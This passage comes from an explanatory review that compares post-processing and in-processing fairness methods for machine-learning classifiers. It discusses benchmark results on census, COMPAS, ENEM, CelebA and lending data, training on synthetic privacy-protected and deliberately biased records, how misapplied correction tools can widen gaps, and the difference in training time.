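The post-processing step had a small data advantage because it fitted its cutoffs on validation records that the other methods did not train on. This probably made little difference on the census datasets, which each had at least half a million records. It may have mattered more on the medical survey, where the confidence intervals were much wider.

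The two-group versions are weak evidence. On two of the census datasets, even the most accurate model had a gap below 1 percentage point, so there was almost nothing to correct.

The experiment's limited scope is more important. It tests only equalized odds on tabular data, with cutoffs that use a person's race at decision time, and it lets post-processing start from the best of many models. No model based on logistic regression came near the best trade-offs shown for the income and health insurance data, so on those tasks the choice of model mattered more than the choice between post-processing and in-processing. A lender that has to use a simple scorecard can't choose among models, and its situation is closer to the counterexamples of Woodworth and colleagues. Cruz and Hardt accept those counterexamples but found no sign of them in their data.

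### Without the group label, and with more classes

Xian and Zhao take Cruz and Hardt's result as a sign that ordinary training produces scores good enough for post-processing. In their own experiments, they hide the group label at decision time. They use Adult, COMPAS, a newer census income dataset, and a text dataset where the task is to identify which of 28 jobs a person has from a short biography. They report that their correction has an advantage over existing post-processing and in-processing methods when the permitted gap is small.

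Zhang and colleagues' two algorithms for more than two classes aim at the same optimal rule and also work without the group label. They mainly compare each algorithm with others of its own type, but they report results for both in one of their additional experiments. It uses Adult, a Brazilian exam dataset (ENEM), census data with five income bands (ACSIncome) and photographs of celebrities (CelebA). The target was a demographic parity gap of at most 0.1 percentage points.

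| Dataset | In-processing: accuracy | In-processing: gap | Post-processing: accuracy | Post-processing: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 82.8% | 0.5 points | 83.2% | 0.5 points |
| ENEM | 29.6% | 1.9 points | 27.5% | 0.6 points |
| ACSIncome | 47.0% | 2.6 points | 44.3% | 5.5 points |
| CelebA | 71.5% | 1.6 points | 73.8% | 1.7 points |

Neither algorithm reached the target on any dataset. In-processing was clearly better on ACSIncome, where it was more accurate and fairer. Post-processing was slightly better on Adult and better on CelebA, since the gaps there were almost equal. Neither was clearly better on ENEM, because the more accurate rule was also less fair.

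The ACSIncome result is the strongest evidence for in-processing in these experiments, but errors in the estimated group probabilities may have limited the correction's performance. Xian and Zhao prove that such errors can reduce accuracy more when the permitted gap is small. They recommend calibrating the estimates when a high level of fairness is required, so that, for example, 30% of the people with an estimate of 0.3 belong to the group. Zhang and colleagues did not calibrate the models' outputs for any post-processing method, because they wanted to test the corrections on their own.

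In another experiment, they made the CelebA task harder by adding groups and classes, and they required equalized odds with a permitted gap of 5 points. With two groups and four classes, both routes had an accuracy of 75.2% and gaps just under 6 points. With four groups and eight classes, post-processing was more accurate (60.9% against 58.5%) and had a smaller gap (8.3 points against 9.1). With eight groups and 16 classes, in-processing was more accurate (48.9% against 46.4%) but had a larger gap (35 points against 26). Both of those gaps are so far above the permitted 5 points that it makes little sense to call either route better.

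#### Combining the routes

Zhang and colleagues also ran the two algorithms in sequence on ENEM and ACSIncome. They trained under the constraint until the gap fell below a threshold, then switched to post-processing. For demographic parity, the threshold was 10 points in one version and 5 in the other. The combination did slightly better in some cases, but its results mostly fell between those of the two methods used alone.

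We would expect this result if both methods aim at the same optimum. The second step can't improve on the optimal trade-off, and stopping the first step early loses some of the progress it would have made. The two-step procedure of Woodworth and colleagues uses the correction for a different purpose, to remove unfairness that the first check missed by chance, so the experiment isn't evidence against it.

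### Training on synthetic records

Organizations that can't share personal records sometimes publish artificial ones with similar statistics. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can affect what they publish, and a number ε sets the limit. At ε = 0.05, adding or changing one record can alter the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.05. This protection requires random noise, which tends to distort the records of small groups most.

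Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested three pre-processing, two in-processing and three post-processing methods on models trained with such records. They used Adult, COMPAS, census income data from Utah and an artificial dataset with built-in bias. For each dataset, they trained three types of model at 12 privacy levels and repeated everything with 20 random seeds. They measured accuracy and fairness on real records.

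The most reliable methods were two post-processing ones, the reject option and the label correction of Hardt and colleagues. A third post-processing method, which tries to equalize error rates while keeping the scores calibrated, gave uneven results. The two in-processing methods were both versions of the reductions method. One reduced the gaps moderately and the other hardly at all.

To summarize the trade-off, Angelozzi and Arcolezi scored each method by

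$$\sqrt{\tfrac12(1-u)^2+\tfrac12 m^2},$$

where u is the accuracy (or a related measure, the F1 score) and m is the gap between groups in either selection rates or true positive rates. Lower scores are better. They compared the better of the two reliable post-processing methods with the better of the two in-processing methods in 11,088 matched cases. Post-processing won 79.2% of them. Against the best pre-processing method, it won 72.8%.

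A large reduction in the gap can make up for a loss of accuracy in the score. A rule with 85% accuracy and a gap of 15 points scores 0.150, while one with 80% accuracy and a gap of 2 points gets the better score of 0.142. The in-processing methods mostly resembled the first rule, with accuracy close to that of the uncorrected model and a larger remaining gap. The 79.2% therefore does not come from a comparison at equal fairness, although Angelozzi and Arcolezi see the same advantage in their plots of accuracy against each gap.

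In the main experiment, the post-processing methods used real records to fit their corrections, while the in-processing methods used only the synthetic ones. Fitting the corrections on privacy-protected records instead did not change the conclusion. Tuning the in-processing methods improved some of their results but did not change the conclusion either.

Post-processing may have the advantage because it only needs the model's outputs to retain some information about who will succeed, while in-processing has to learn both the prediction and the fairness correction from distorted records. The advantage doesn't extend to every kind of fairness. Across all methods, the fairness corrections reduced the difference in accuracy between groups in only 40% of cases and increased it by 2 percentage points on average.

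### Training on biased records

All these experiments judge accuracy by recorded outcomes, which may be biased. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, avoid this problem by generating artificial data from a known rule. They damage the training records in a controlled way, apply a fairness method, and check how often its decisions on undamaged data agree with the rule.

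Their main test follows a theorem by Blum and Stangl (2020). A minority makes up 20% of the population, and the known rule accepts about the same share of both groups. Random noise flips 40% of the outcomes. The test then biases the training records by deleting some of the minority's successful cases. According to the theorem, with enough data, the known rule is among the most accurate rules that satisfy equalized odds on the biased records. In this setting, a fairness constraint can increase accuracy on data without the deletions.

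The in-processing method, again a version of the reductions method, agreed with the known rule in 84% of cases on average when trained on 300 records, 94% with 3,000 and 98% with 30,000. The post-processing method, which used group-specific cutoffs, gave very similar results. In a few trials with 300 records and at least 90% of the minority's successes deleted, the post-processing method could not run because the original model gave everyone in a group the same decision.

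Cutoffs can repair this kind of damage because it leaves the order within the minority intact. Among minority members whom the known rule accepts, 60% succeed. If 40% of the successes disappear from the records, the apparent success rate falls to 36 in 76, or 47%, and a model with a cutoff of 50% rejects these people. Among those whom the rule rejects, the apparent rate falls from 40% to 29%. Any cutoff for the minority between 29% and 47% therefore restores the right decisions, in line with the theorem of Goethals and colleagues.

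The same calculation suggests why small amounts of bias may need no correction. Deleting 20% of the successes lowers the first rate only to 55%, still above 50%. In the experiment with 3,000 records, when 20% or fewer of the successes were missing, the model without a fairness method agreed with the known rule more often than the constrained model did.

#### When the groups really differ

Neither method recovered the known rule when the rule accepted different shares of the two groups. If the rule accepts 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority, its true positive rates on the noisy outcomes are 60% and 86%. Because these rates differ, the rule itself violates equalized odds, and a method that enforces equalized odds has to deviate from it. In this case, in-processing agreed with the rule for only 42% of the minority, below the 50% expected from random coin flips.

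Post-processing generally did worse than in-processing in these cases. It also did worse when the damage was that one feature was deleted for some of the minority. In-processing stayed above 95% agreement for most amounts of missing data, while post-processing's agreement fell in one of the groups as more data went missing.

But the two methods were held to different levels of fairness. Akpinar and colleagues point out that the post-processing tool enforced exact equality on the biased records, while the in-processing method gave equal weight to accuracy and fairness and could leave a small gap. Cruz and Hardt's version of post-processing, published a year later, allows partial fairness, so the two methods can be compared at equal gaps. Without that comparison, the experiment shows the harm of enforcing exact equality on biased records more than a weakness of post-processing.

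### When a correction makes the gap larger

Some poor results for post-processing come from the way developers apply it. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one standard cutoff tool to eight prediction tasks from seven independent data sources, in fields including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The study did not test in-processing, but the failures it describes can distort any comparison between the two approaches.

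The tool was set to equalize selection rates. Among the 14 combinations of model and task with an initial gap above 20 percentage points, the gap shrank in nine. Among the four with an initial gap below 5 points, the gap grew in three. The largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

The five failures at large initial gaps have two causes. Four occurred in the COMPAS and census income data, where the measured gap depended on tiny groups. The COMPAS test data contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could change the Native American selection rate from 0% to 100%. When Narla counted only groups with at least 30 test records, the gap shrank in 13 of the 14 combinations.

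The last failure involved a random forest that predicted students' results. Narla had fitted the cutoffs on the model's own training records, as in the examples in the software's documentation. A random forest fits those records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its scores for new people. The correction increased the gap from 24 points to 36. With cutoffs fitted on records that were not used to train the model, the gap fell to less than 1 point.

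A lending example shows why the performance measure has to match too. Before the correction, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Afterwards the two rates were nearly equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. The correction tool chose cutoffs that maximize *balanced accuracy*, which gives defaulters and non-defaulters equal weight however few defaulters there are, while the original model used a cutoff of one half.

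Narla acknowledges that the reported accuracy losses combine the effects of fairness and a new objective. On the law school data, for example, the correction reduced a gradient-boosting model's accuracy by 15.9 points, but we can't tell how much of that loss was due to fairness. A study that compared such a number with the accuracy of a constrained model would make post-processing seem to reduce accuracy far more than it does.

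### The claim that in-processing gives the best trade-off

Experiments don't support the common view that in-processing is better than post-processing as a general rule. Ferrara states that in-processing typically reaches the best trade-off between usefulness and fairness, and Cruz and Hardt describe a widespread assumption that post-processing is inferior. The evidence against this view is strongest for equalized odds on tabular data when decisions may use the group label. In that setting, the largest comparison found no in-processing model that was clearly better than correcting the most accurate scores.

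Without the group label, the evidence is mixed. In Zhang and colleagues' results, each approach does better on some datasets, while the neural networks in the FRAPPÉ experiments gave similar trade-offs with either. In-processing is therefore sometimes better, as in the ACSIncome result. It can also be better for very restricted models, but the large benchmarks provide little evidence about those.

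Part of the disagreement may arise because some studies use label flipping to represent all post-processing. But label correction did well in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark despite having the least information, possibly because the in-processing methods were learning from such poor records.

There is much less evidence on regression. Angelozzi and Arcolezi leave it to future work because their benchmark and its underlying software are built for yes-or-no outcomes. In the most direct comparison, by Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, post-processing did at least as well as in-processing. That comparison used only two datasets and one in-processing method, so it can't support a general conclusion.

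### Training time

The difference in computing time and memory is easier to establish. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments, the two versions of the reductions method took 10 to 100 times as long as training the same gradient-boosting model without a constraint. They also needed more memory, and their jobs received 64 gigabytes instead of the usual minimum of 16. Post-processing added little to the training time. Most of the added time went into computing scores for the validation records, and solving the linear program usually took a few seconds.

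However, the in-processing method FairGBM took only slightly longer than ordinary gradient boosting, because it adjusts the constraint while it builds a single model.

Extra computing can also affect accuracy. Some of the constrained models were more accurate on test data than any unconstrained gradient-boosting model, and Cruz and Hardt suggest that longer training may be one reason. A strict comparison would give both methods the same amount of computing, so the university could use the time saved by post-processing to search more widely for an accurate base model.

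The difference grows when the university wants to compare several permitted gaps, because it usually has to rerun the reductions method for each one.
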